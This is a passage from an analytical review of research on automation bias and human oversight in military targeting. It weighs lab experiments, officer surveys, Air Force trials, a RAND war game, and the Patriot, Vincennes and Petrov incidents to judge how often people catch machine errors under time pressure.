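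The 30-second limit lowered accuracy by about as much when people worked alone as when they had help. Without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it fell from 80 to 71 percent when the chatbot was right and from 20 to 12 percent when it was wrong. When the chatbot was right, these users still did far better under the limit than people working alone with unlimited time. Shaw and Nave counted unanswered questions as incorrect, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from people who ran out of time.

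When Shaw and Nave pooled their three studies, however, they found that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost no change to a tenfold increase. It also compares surrender with *successful* resistance, in which a person rejects the wrong answer and finds the right one. Without a time limit, people who had consulted a wrong chatbot did this about 18 percent of the time, and rejected its answer but still got the question wrong about 6 percent of the time. With the limit, those shares were about 6 and 14 percent. People with the limit therefore rejected wrong answers nearly as often as those without it (about 20 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent), but less than a third of those who did so then answered correctly, compared with about three-quarters without the limit.

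This distinction matters for a person reviewing targets. If she rejects a wrong label and nobody fires as a result, it does no harm that she had no time to identify the object. But if she has to supply the right label herself, a hurried rejection can replace the machine's mistake with her own.

### Why pressure raises reliance in some designs and not in others

| Experiment | When people see the advice | What the clock limits | Change in reliance under pressure |
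|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | With the problem | The whole problem | Agreement with poor advice rises from 41 to 59 percent |
| Swaroop and colleagues | After their own answer | The whole problem, with 20 seconds suggested for revising | Agreement with poor advice rises from 36 to 44 percent |
| Cao and colleagues | After their own answer | Studying the problem | No consistent change |
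| Cao and colleagues | After their own answer | Reconsidering | Usually falls |
| Shaw and Nave | When they ask for it | The whole question | Use and following of wrong answers hardly change |

People under time pressure tend to do whatever is quickest, which depends on the design of the task. Accepting a recommendation is quickest when it is already on the screen. Once people have given their own answer, keeping it is quickest, so time pressure at that stage makes them less likely to take advice, whether good or bad. Opening a chatbot, asking it a question and reading the reply takes time, so with a 30-second limit, going with a first guess can be quicker. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments with different tasks, and no single experiment has varied all of these features. It accounts for the results better than a general rule that time pressure makes people defer to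 machines.

Most targeting software resembles the first arrangement in the table, because an analyst sees the label "hostile" as soon as she sees the dot and can accept it with one click. On this evidence, a short deadline should make her rely on the software more. Making her record her own identification first would weaken this effect but take longer. In Swaroop and colleagues' trials under time pressure, the half of participants who copied the AI most scored 70 percent on hard puzzles when they had to answer before seeing its advice, and 55 percent when they saw the advice straight away.

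Reliance also depends on how hard the advice is to check. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people sorting shapes asked for automated help more often, and were more influenced by it, when the items were difficult. A deadline makes every item harder relative to the time available. In the alien puzzles, participants could quickly confirm that the second-best medicine worked, but they had to go through the remaining rules to learn that a better one existed. Similarly, an analyst can see within seconds that a dot isn't sending an airliner's signal, which fits the label "hostile". Ruling out an airliner with a broken radio takes longer, so an analyst facing a deadline drops that part of the check first.

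More time sometimes helps. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people with more time to decide moved further from the AI's suggestion and closer to their own knowledge. They also cite a study by Levy and colleagues in which participants annotating clinical notes spent extra time on items where the AI's suggestion was wrong, but were still less accurate on those items than on the rest. These participants may have sensed a problem without knowing how to solve it.

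### Following a robot out of a smoky building

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) used a simulated emergency, which is closer to real danger than a countdown on a screen. A robot guided each participant to a room, and for half of them it navigated badly. Then smoke filled the corridor and a fire alarm sounded. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it fail a few minutes earlier, although they could have left by the way they came in. In smaller follow-up trials, most people did not take that familiar exit even when the robot pointed them towards a dark room with no visible way out.

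This is hard to reconcile with algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon a machine after seeing it make a mistake. Perhaps people treated guiding visitors and guiding evacuations as separate skills, or assumed that a building would not deploy an emergency robot that didn't work. Some may also have suspected that the fire was staged and played along. Because every participant faced the alarm, the experiment cannot separate the effect of urgency from the effect of having a robot to follow. Still, it shows that one visible failure may not be enough to make people hesitate.

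### From the laboratory to the operations room

Laboratory stakes are small. Swaroop and colleagues paid $7, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each group. In Shaw and Nave's third study, people who earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they were right, rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 percent of the time, up from 20 percent. Either the money or the immediate feedback could have caused the improvement, so the study does not show that high stakes alone would make an officer more careful. An officer with lives at stake may wait months for feedback, or never receive it.

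Experimenters also set the error rates. The advice was wrong on 12 percent of events in the simulated cockpit, 30 percent of the later mammograms and about half of the chatbot questions. Experimenters need frequent errors to measure how people respond to them, but these also give participants more chances to become suspicious. If software erred once in a hundred cases, people would probably catch a smaller share of the errors, though far fewer errors would reach them. Multiplying the error rate of a real headquarters' software by the percentage missed in one of these studies therefore won't give the number of errors its staff miss.

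Most participants are students or paid online volunteers. This may matter less than it seems, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, and the pilots who shut down their engines were professionals. But experience did help the radiologists considerably. The evidence on experts is weakest for fast decisions. The countdown experiments by Swaroop and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave used members of the public and students, and Swaroop and colleagues say they do not know whether experts would behave the same way under time pressure.

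The experiments were also short. The cockpit flights lasted 67 minutes in all and the alien puzzles 20, which left volunteers little time to grow complacent or to learn where the systems tend to fail. Someone who works with the same software for two years could become more complacent than any volunteer, but could also learn its weaknesses, as some of Maven's users did.

The time pressure was also mild. In the alien puzzles, it cut the time per decision by a little under half. The air campaign against Iran raised the possibility of reviews shrinking from two hours to 14 minutes, or to 86 seconds. No experiment has measured how many errors people would still catch after cuts that large.

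## Experiments and war games on military decisions

Most laboratory volunteers have no military training and have never had to answer for a decision to shoot. Several research teams have therefore designed military tasks, and some have recruited cadets or serving personnel. Their results differ widely. In one pair of experiments, people changed most of their target identifications when a robot's random answers contradicted them. But West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice, and Israeli personnel trusted targeting software less than they trusted human intelligence officers. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers measured reliance and how much the participants could see for themselves.

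### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries a simplified air-defence task. Participants used a few visible features, such as tail shape, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds, a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then suggested an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

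Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, people who knew a little would trust it too much, and people who knew a lot would fall in between. They scored each person's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI. With other characteristics held constant, the chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 percent at the lowest score, rose to 25 percent at scores in between, and fell to 16 percent at the highest.

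In this curve, a change of answer counts the same whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, so the curve shows how much the AI influenced people but not how often it misled them. Participants also got only 53 percent of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by switching. If they believed that the algorithm was well tested, they arguably switched too rarely. The participants who had done worst in practice provide better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. When an algorithm offered them a correction, those with the least AI background were right about 50 percent of the time, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most. However, few participants had a strong background, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both quiz questions about AI completely correctly.

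Skill made some difference. People who got all five practice aircraft wrong changed their answers in response to more than 25 percent of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18 percent for those who got all five right. The best performers followed the AI about 20 percent of the time when it was described as "extensively tested" and 16 percent of the time when it was described as "still undergoing testing." A warning that software is unfinished may therefore do little to make an analyst more careful with it.

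Switching was about three percentage points higher in the harder rounds. These rounds had both a shorter time limit and more heavily hidden aircraft, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of time and poor visibility. The time limit also applied to the first identification, before any advice arrived, and laboratory studies have found the weakest effects of time pressure under this arrangement.

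### Cadets and civilians at the same task

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets training to become Army officers at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets did the task in May 2025. The main analysis covers only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check an aircraft's features against a guide.

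Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the trials analysed (20 of 516), and civilians did so in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). These percentages are low partly because they include the trials in which the AI was right, which were about half the total. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it.

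Even these totals make the rate look lower than it is, because they seem to include trials in which the participant had already chosen the wrong answer and the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues say they limited the analysis to advice that contradicted the first answer. But the design should have produced about 524 easy trials with AI advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians. Those numbers are close to the totals they report, so they appear to have divided by all the easy trials with AI advice.

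An air-defence unit needs to know how often analysts give up a correct answer after wrong advice from the software. A rough estimate can start from the practice rounds, in which cadets got 77 percent of the aircraft right and civilians 52 percent. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice contradicted a right answer in about 200 of the cadets' trials and 410 of the civilians'.

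| Wrong advice followed, as a share of | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer (rough estimate) | about 10% | about 35% |

The cadets do better on every measure, with a larger lead on the last. But civilians who scored 52 percent on a choice between two options were close to guessing, so many of the correct answers they abandoned were probably lucky guesses. Part of the cadets' advantage may come from being able to recognize what they were shown.

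Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians. They call this algorithm aversion and conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice. This conclusion is doubtful because the percentages are again calculated from all trials, and only about half of the trials had correct advice. Participants therefore kept their first answer in roughly nine out of ten trials with correct advice. Many must have kept it because it was right and the AI agreed. If the cadets were as accurate as they were during practice, only about 60 of their 516 trials offered correct advice when their first answer was wrong, which is too few for a firm comparison. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the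 AI from confidence in one's first answer.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this training may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Their regression gives the idea little support, because participants with a stronger background in AI did not make fewer of these errors after controlling for group. Other differences between the groups could also explain the result. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI tools and seen them make mistakes. The civilians came from nine countries. The cadets were volunteers, 45 percent of those invited, who took part for a small amount of course credit and may have tried harder.

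Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing", while the young civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person hardly mattered to the cadets. Their response to testing suggests a strength in military training, because an army should want its officers to take test results seriously. It also suggests a weakness, because officers who do so depend on the people who run and report the tests. Here the description was false, since the "tested" advisers were as unreliable as the untested ones.

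The experiment also measured only commission errors, in which people follow incorrect advice. Participants who received no advice could not revise their answer, so the experiment cannot show whether cadets would overlook a hostile aircraft that the software had failed to flag.

### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They told participants they were controlling an armed drone, and showed them pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. Each photograph was marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion,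 and participants chose again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot disagreed with participants half the time, at random. When it did, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment (135 people, mostly students) and 67.3 percent in the second (423 people online). They reversed their decisions about whether to kill in 61.9 and 66.7 percent of cases, respectively. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their minds.

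In the first experiment, 72.1 percent of participants' first answers were right, but after the robot disagreed, only 53.8 percent of their final answers were. In the second, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The robot agreed in the other half of the trials and did not reduce accuracy there, so the average loss over a whole session was about half as large, roughly 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

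Most participants had some reason to change their answers. On average they were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers, and those who changed them had been less confident than those who did not. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. It is sensible for someone who is unsure to defer to a partner she believes is better. Their mistake was to believe the robot was better, since it had told them it could be wrong and they never saw any evidence that it was good at the task.

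Participants also had little chance of finding out that the robot was guessing, because nobody told them which answers were right. They could not have learned much from how often it disagreed with them, because there were only 12 trials. Suppose a participant is right 72 percent of the time and a good robot 90 percent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about four trials in 12 on average, and on six or more about one time in six. Six disagreements would therefore not have proved that the robot was useless.

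### Why the cadets and the drone pilots behaved so differently

The published figures exaggerate the gap. The 3.9 percent for cadets is a share of all trials, including those without wrong advice, while the 58.3 and 67.3 percent are shares of only the trials in which the robot disagreed. On the rough estimate above, which is closer to like-for-like, cadets deferred about one time in ten, civilians judging aircraft about one time in three, and Holbrook's participants about two times in three.

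The last two groups were both civilians, so military training cannot explain the difference between them. The difference in tasks probably explains much of it. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare three features with a guide. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol that had already vanished, so thinking longer would not have given them more information. The aircraft task also began with five practice rounds in which participants learned how well they performed, whereas the drone task gave no feedback on accuracy.

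The robot's physical presence and manner had little effect on how much people deferred to it. In the first experiment, people deferred about as much to a robot projected on a screen as to a life-sized one in the room. In the second, they reversed their identifications 67.9 percent of the time with a talkative humanoid and 65.1 percent of the time with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box.

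Real targeting involves some of both tasks. An analyst who can look again at the radar track is in a similar position to the cadets. An analyst who receives software's conclusion about months of telephone records but cannot examine them is closer to Holbrook's participants. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble military procedures for identifying targets, and they call for tests with military and police personnel. Their experiments help show how far people will defer when they have nothing else to go on, even when they have just seen pictures of children and of a drone strike's devastation, but cannot show how often an armed force puts its people in that position.

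Participants in both experiments were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than an identification of enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to kill somewhat more than bad advice to hold fire. This is reassuring about civilian deaths, but it might concern a military that fears missing a real threat.

### A rifle, a camera and a label

Dobos and colleagues tested what happens when people can see the target themselves. In 2024 they asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to act as gunners protecting a reconnaissance team. Each trainee watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached or walked past the team. They could shoot the stranger by clicking a mouse. The stranger carried a weapon in some clips and a camera or telephone in others. Some clips had no labels, some had correct labels like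 those image-recognition software produces, and some had wrong ones. The orders allowed participants to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants relied on what they could see for themselves, perhaps because the briefing had warned them that the labels might be inaccurate. They argue that both optimists and pessimists about military AI have assumed too quickly that soldiers will pay attention to it.

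Participants ignored the labels, but their own judgment was often poor in one series of clips. The published coefficients imply that, with the clearer footage and averaged across the other conditions, they made the right decision about 93 percent of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when he held a camera. Most of them therefore shot a man holding a camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of these errors but did not. In the other series, participants were right more than 90 percent of the time with clear footage, so the labels could not have improved their decisions much.

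With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, perhaps of several percentage points, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply defer to whatever is on the screen. Trainees who expected a threat saw one despite the software's label, so removing the AI would not have helped the man with the camera. Over-reliance on AI is only one way a person can fail as a safeguard.

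### Serving personnel and a copy of a real system

The largest study of military personnel is *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface of a targeting system in military use and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they report strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

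*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information, and they found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations, but argues that legal scholars have so often repeated the claim that soldiers will approve AI recommendations without scrutiny that it risks being accepted without evidence.

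The participants and the interface are much closer to real targeting than those in the earlier experiments, and the result should lower confidence that soldiers defer to AI because it is AI. But officers can trust software less than human analysts and still rely on it too much, because approval rates do not measure how many errors they catch. Suppose officers approve 95 percent of the strikes that human analysts propose and 85 percent of those that software proposes, and 30 percent of the software's proposals are wrong. Out of every 100 software proposals, officers reject 15, so even if every rejection is correct, they still approve half of the 30 wrong ones.

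The effect of the extra information is ambiguous for the same reason. *Black Box Warfare* credits "explainable AI" features with more thoughtful evaluation. The explanations could close the gap by helping people recognise sound recommendations, which would be an improvement. But they could also close it by making every recommendation look better supported, which would lead people to approve more bad strikes as well. Distinguishing between these effects would require an experiment that plants wrong recommendations among right ones, as the aircraft experiments did.

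Shereshevsky thinks the number of targets AI can identify may be a greater danger than bias. The laws of war allow armed forces to attack lawful targets but do not require them to, and forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. In an illustration from the essay, human analysts might identify 100 targets in a year, and an AI system 50 in a day, or 18,250 in a year. Officers who approved 80 percent of the analysts' targets and only 20 percent of the AI's would approve 80 strikes in the first case and 3,650 in the second, more than 45 times as many despite their intense distrust of the software.

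Shereshevsky says this part of the argument is theoretical, and nobody knows whether states in a bitter war would strike less without such systems. But experiments on single decisions cannot settle how much harm the software causes, because they measure the share of recommendations that people approve, and the number of strikes depends just as much on how many recommendations people receive.

### What officers say they trust

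In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, about what would make them trust AI (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). He used a *conjoint experiment*, in which respondents judge descriptions of systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. The nine features covered how forces use a system, with what results and under what oversight (*Trust but verify*, Modern War Institute).

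For strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad, officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left some control to people and was subject to international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko (2024) reports in *Trust but verify* that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal power. Younger soldiers may have similar reservations. Kahn and colleagues cite a survey by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which military cadets were open to AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight.

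Lushenko argues that these findings contradict scholars who claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. The findings are evidence against the claim that officers hold naive opinions, but they are much weaker evidence about deference, because people can act against the opinions they give in a questionnaire, as the pilots in the engine-fire simulation did. A survey also gives officers unlimited time to think and describes every feature of the system, while an officer in a headquarters may have neither the time nor the information.

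Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may also support the use of systems they do not trust. The gap between trust and reliance that psychologists found in individual operators may therefore be wider in an army, where officers can be ordered to use a system or feel that rivals leave them no alternative. Surveys are a good way to learn which safeguards officers would value, but a poor way to predict whether officers will still look closely at a target after reviewing hundreds that day.

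### Plans in seconds

The US Air Force has run trials that come closer to the pace of real operations. Military Times' *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (2025) describes a four-day exercise at the service's battle lab at Nellis, in Nevada. Software developed under the Maven Smart System gave targeting teams recommendations in real time, to speed up decisions and "reduce cognitive load". Achieving either aim would not show whether the teams noticed bad recommendations.

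In a related series of trials in 2025, the Air Force compared how well software and human planners drew up battle plans. Officials reported that the software produced several times as many options in seconds as the planners did in about a quarter of an hour. After one trial, they acknowledged that not all of the software's plans were workable. After a later trial, they reported that nearly all of the best-performing software's options were valid, compared with about half of the human planners'.

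The improvement is evidence that fast plans need not be careless. But it compares the best software with ordinary human teams, and the problems came from an exercise whose designers knew what a valid answer looked like. A real enemy may create a situation in which no one has tested the software.

These trials also don't account for the work of checking the software's plans. Suppose software offers ten plans in ten seconds and an officer needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes half an hour, twice as long as the human planners needed to write theirs. She has to check if only half of the plans are valid, but she will probably stop if 97 in 100 are, for the same reasons it made sense for the air-defence analyst to stop checking accurate labels. She will then discover the three invalid plans only by carrying them out. Trials that score the plans and the planners separately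 cannot detect this problem. To measure it, the Air Force would have to insert some invalid plans and count how many its officers approved.

### When two sides' machines meet

All of these experiments tested one person or one team working with a machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation can also create over-reliance even if its operators are unbiased, for instance by instructing them to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and they suggest experiments on teams to test this. A single-user experiment also cannot show how an opponent would respond to a mistake.

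*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a war game about a crisis in East Asia. Players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could choose how much freedom to give them. Some players gave their systems more autonomy to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems then contributed to an escalation that the players had not intended.

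This resembles the flash war that Scharre fears. Commanders in the game loosened their control partly because people were too slow, but also to impress the other side, as a government might by putting bombers on alert. The argument about speed leaves out this second motive. The pressure to relax a rule that keeps people in the loop could therefore be greatest in a crisis, when relaxing it sends the strongest message.

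Researchers cannot estimate how likely such an escalation is from a single game. The game's designers decided in advance how the machines would react, so part of the result follows from their assumptions, and players who know that nobody will die may take risks that real commanders would not. Games are more useful for finding sequences of events that planners had not considered. To estimate the risk of one of those sequences, researchers would have to play the crisis many times, with human control in some games and autonomous fire in others, and with error rates and reaction times taken from real systems.

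## What accident investigations show

Crews using air-defence systems have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft, and official inquiries have reconstructed what their screens displayed and how long they had to decide. These crews believed that lives depended on their decisions, a belief that no experiment can reproduce.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot, a US Army air-defence system, finds objects by radar, classifies them and can fire interceptors at them. It has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. Its main task during the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. A panel of Pentagon advisers, the Defense Science Board (2005), judged that it had intercepted eight and probably all nine of the missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

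The first was a British Tornado returning to base. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Friendly aircraft are supposed to answer a coded radio query known as IFF (identification, friend or foe), but the Tornado did not. The crew believed that a missile was heading towards them and fired. A British inquiry later judged that they had about a minute to decide.

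*Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes what followed. Commanders wanted a second look before any further shot, so they put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor's seeker to find, and it detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

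The crew that shot down the Tornado clearly made a commission error by following a wrong classification. The second shooting is less clearly a case of over-reliance. The director believed in a missile that did not exist, but also either did not know what mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The standby arrangement had put a person back in the loop, but the action that counted as approval looked like a preparatory step.

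Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that in some of the Patriot incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong track. Outsiders cannot check every detail, because the Defense Science Board's full report is classified.

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had taught operators to trust the software, an approach that would have suited a heavy missile attack. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that a series of tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified objects. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army also admitted that officers had trained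 mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

The sky over Iraq also differed greatly from the one they had trained for. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. With about 60 batteries deployed, the Defense Science Board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were five million sightings and the software mistook one in a million for a missile, it would have reported five false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Even with that low error rate, more than a third of its missile warnings would have been false.

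Telling the crews to be more sceptical would have helped only if they had some way to check. The Defense Science Board found that IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It also found that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links to other radars and sometimes to its own headquarters. In the checking rule, this means that q, the chance that a check would reveal an error, was low.

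### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles, recorded on tape the data available to the crew. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares these tapes with the crew's testimony. Times in the table are GMT.

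| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, with IFF code 6760 | Standing orders treated any track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | Climbing through about 6,000 feet, still with code 6760 | A sailor reports a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and another tags the track as an F-14 |
| 06:51 | Climbing through about 7,000 feet | An officer suggests that it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge this |
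| 06:52 | Climbing through about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire although the aircraft has reached 20 nautical miles, the range at which he had planned to shoot |
| 06:53 | Climbing from about 10,500 to 12,000 feet | Late in this minute, a sailor begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | The captain turns the firing key |

The captain had known of a possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and he spent most of that time directing a gun battle with Iranian speedboats. One of the ship's two guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots so the other could fire. The turn threw books and equipment off the desks in the control room.

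The mistaken F-14 code probably came from a different aircraft. The sailor had selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds, but his equipment kept querying the area near Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis "identified the aircraft in question as a civilian aircraft", but the Navy's investigation does not support this. In an endorsement attached to the investigation, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to judge that. Aegis correctly recorded a steady climb, but the IFF code it recorded was of a kind that both civilian and military aircraft can transmit, so its data did not establish the aircraft's identity. The only identification in the system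 was "F-14", which a crew member had entered.

Most of the key decision-makers on the *Vincennes* never looked at the aircraft's altitude data, although people often describe the case as a crew rejecting correct data from its machine. The captain relied on his air-warfare officer, who relied on a sailor's increasingly agitated reports. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote that a glance at the console in front of the officer would have shown the aircraft climbing. The officer testified that he had "no reason to doubt" colleagues he knew were reliable. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had used the Aegis system as his only source.

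The display design made this failure more likely. The large screens that the captain and his advisers watched could not show altitude in real time. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number on a smaller display, remember it and compare it with the next one. Crowe recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The captain had also moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to a new position with radio duties, and a less experienced officer had taken his old one. Crist thought this had removed a second check on the information reaching the captain.

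Navy doctors who advised the investigators suggested *scenario fulfilment* as an explanation, in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief. The crew had reason to expect an attack because intelligence had warned of one that weekend, Iranian F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS *Stark* the year before. The airliner had also left 27 minutes late, and it did not answer warnings on the distress frequencies, probably because its pilots were busy talking to air traffic controllers.

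The crew of the USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft and saw it climbing. The ship's captain judged it no threat, partly because it was not emitting a fighter's radar signals. This suggests that the data were good enough for a correct decision, though the *Sides* was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

### Two services, two kinds of training

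Patriot and Aegis have similar manual and automatic modes, but Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army relied more on automation and the Navy more on human judgement. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. An Army board found that Patriot training emphasised "rote drills", and Hawley describes a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system without question. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify a track, even in automatic modes, and a 1991 Navy training manual states that IFF may be faulty.

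| | Patriot and the Tornado | Aegis on the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's output | Wrong: an aircraft classified as a missile | Right about the climb, inconclusive about identity |
| Crew's belief | A missile was attacking them | An F-14 was diving towards them |
| Time to decide | About 1 minute | About 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Would closer attention to the machine's data have helped? | Probably not, without another source | Probably |

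Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach removes the risk, which seems right, but their comparison cannot establish which approach is safer. The manual dates from three years after the *Vincennes* shooting, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had trained. Its guidance was also not neutral, because sailors who were short of time and had no correct IFF reply were to assume that the contact was an enemy. The missions also differed, and ballistic missiles leave so little time that a largely manual Patriot might have failed to stop them.

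After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could get permission. Luckily, there were no more missiles to stop. The rule would have prevented both shootings, but in a longer missile campaign it could have led to more deaths than it prevented.

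The two accidents support different remedies. Patriot's crews needed to know that the software misclassified aircraft, and they needed another source to check it against. The crew of the *Vincennes* needed to look at accurate data they already had. No single order about how much to trust machines would have suited both, since trusting them less would not have helped the *Vincennes* crew and trusting them more would have been dangerous for Patriot's. Lee and See's idea of functional specificity fits both cases, because a radar's altitude reading can deserve far more trust than a judgement about what the aircraft is.

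### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He had a few minutes to advise his superiors. He treated the warning as false because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he doubted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently caused the false alarm.

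Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that Petrov is the kind of person people imagine when they call for a human in the loop. His decision proves that a person can stop a machine's error, but one success is very weak evidence of how often that would happen. If only one officer in five would have dismissed the warning, this outcome still had a 20 percent chance. An officer who dismissed every warning would also have been right that night, but would have been wrong about a real attack. Petrov later said he had been only about half sure.

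The sample is also skewed toward errors that people survived to investigate. People celebrate an officer who correctly rejects a nuclear warning, but if one had wrongly accepted it, the resulting war might have killed everyone who could have investigated the mistake.

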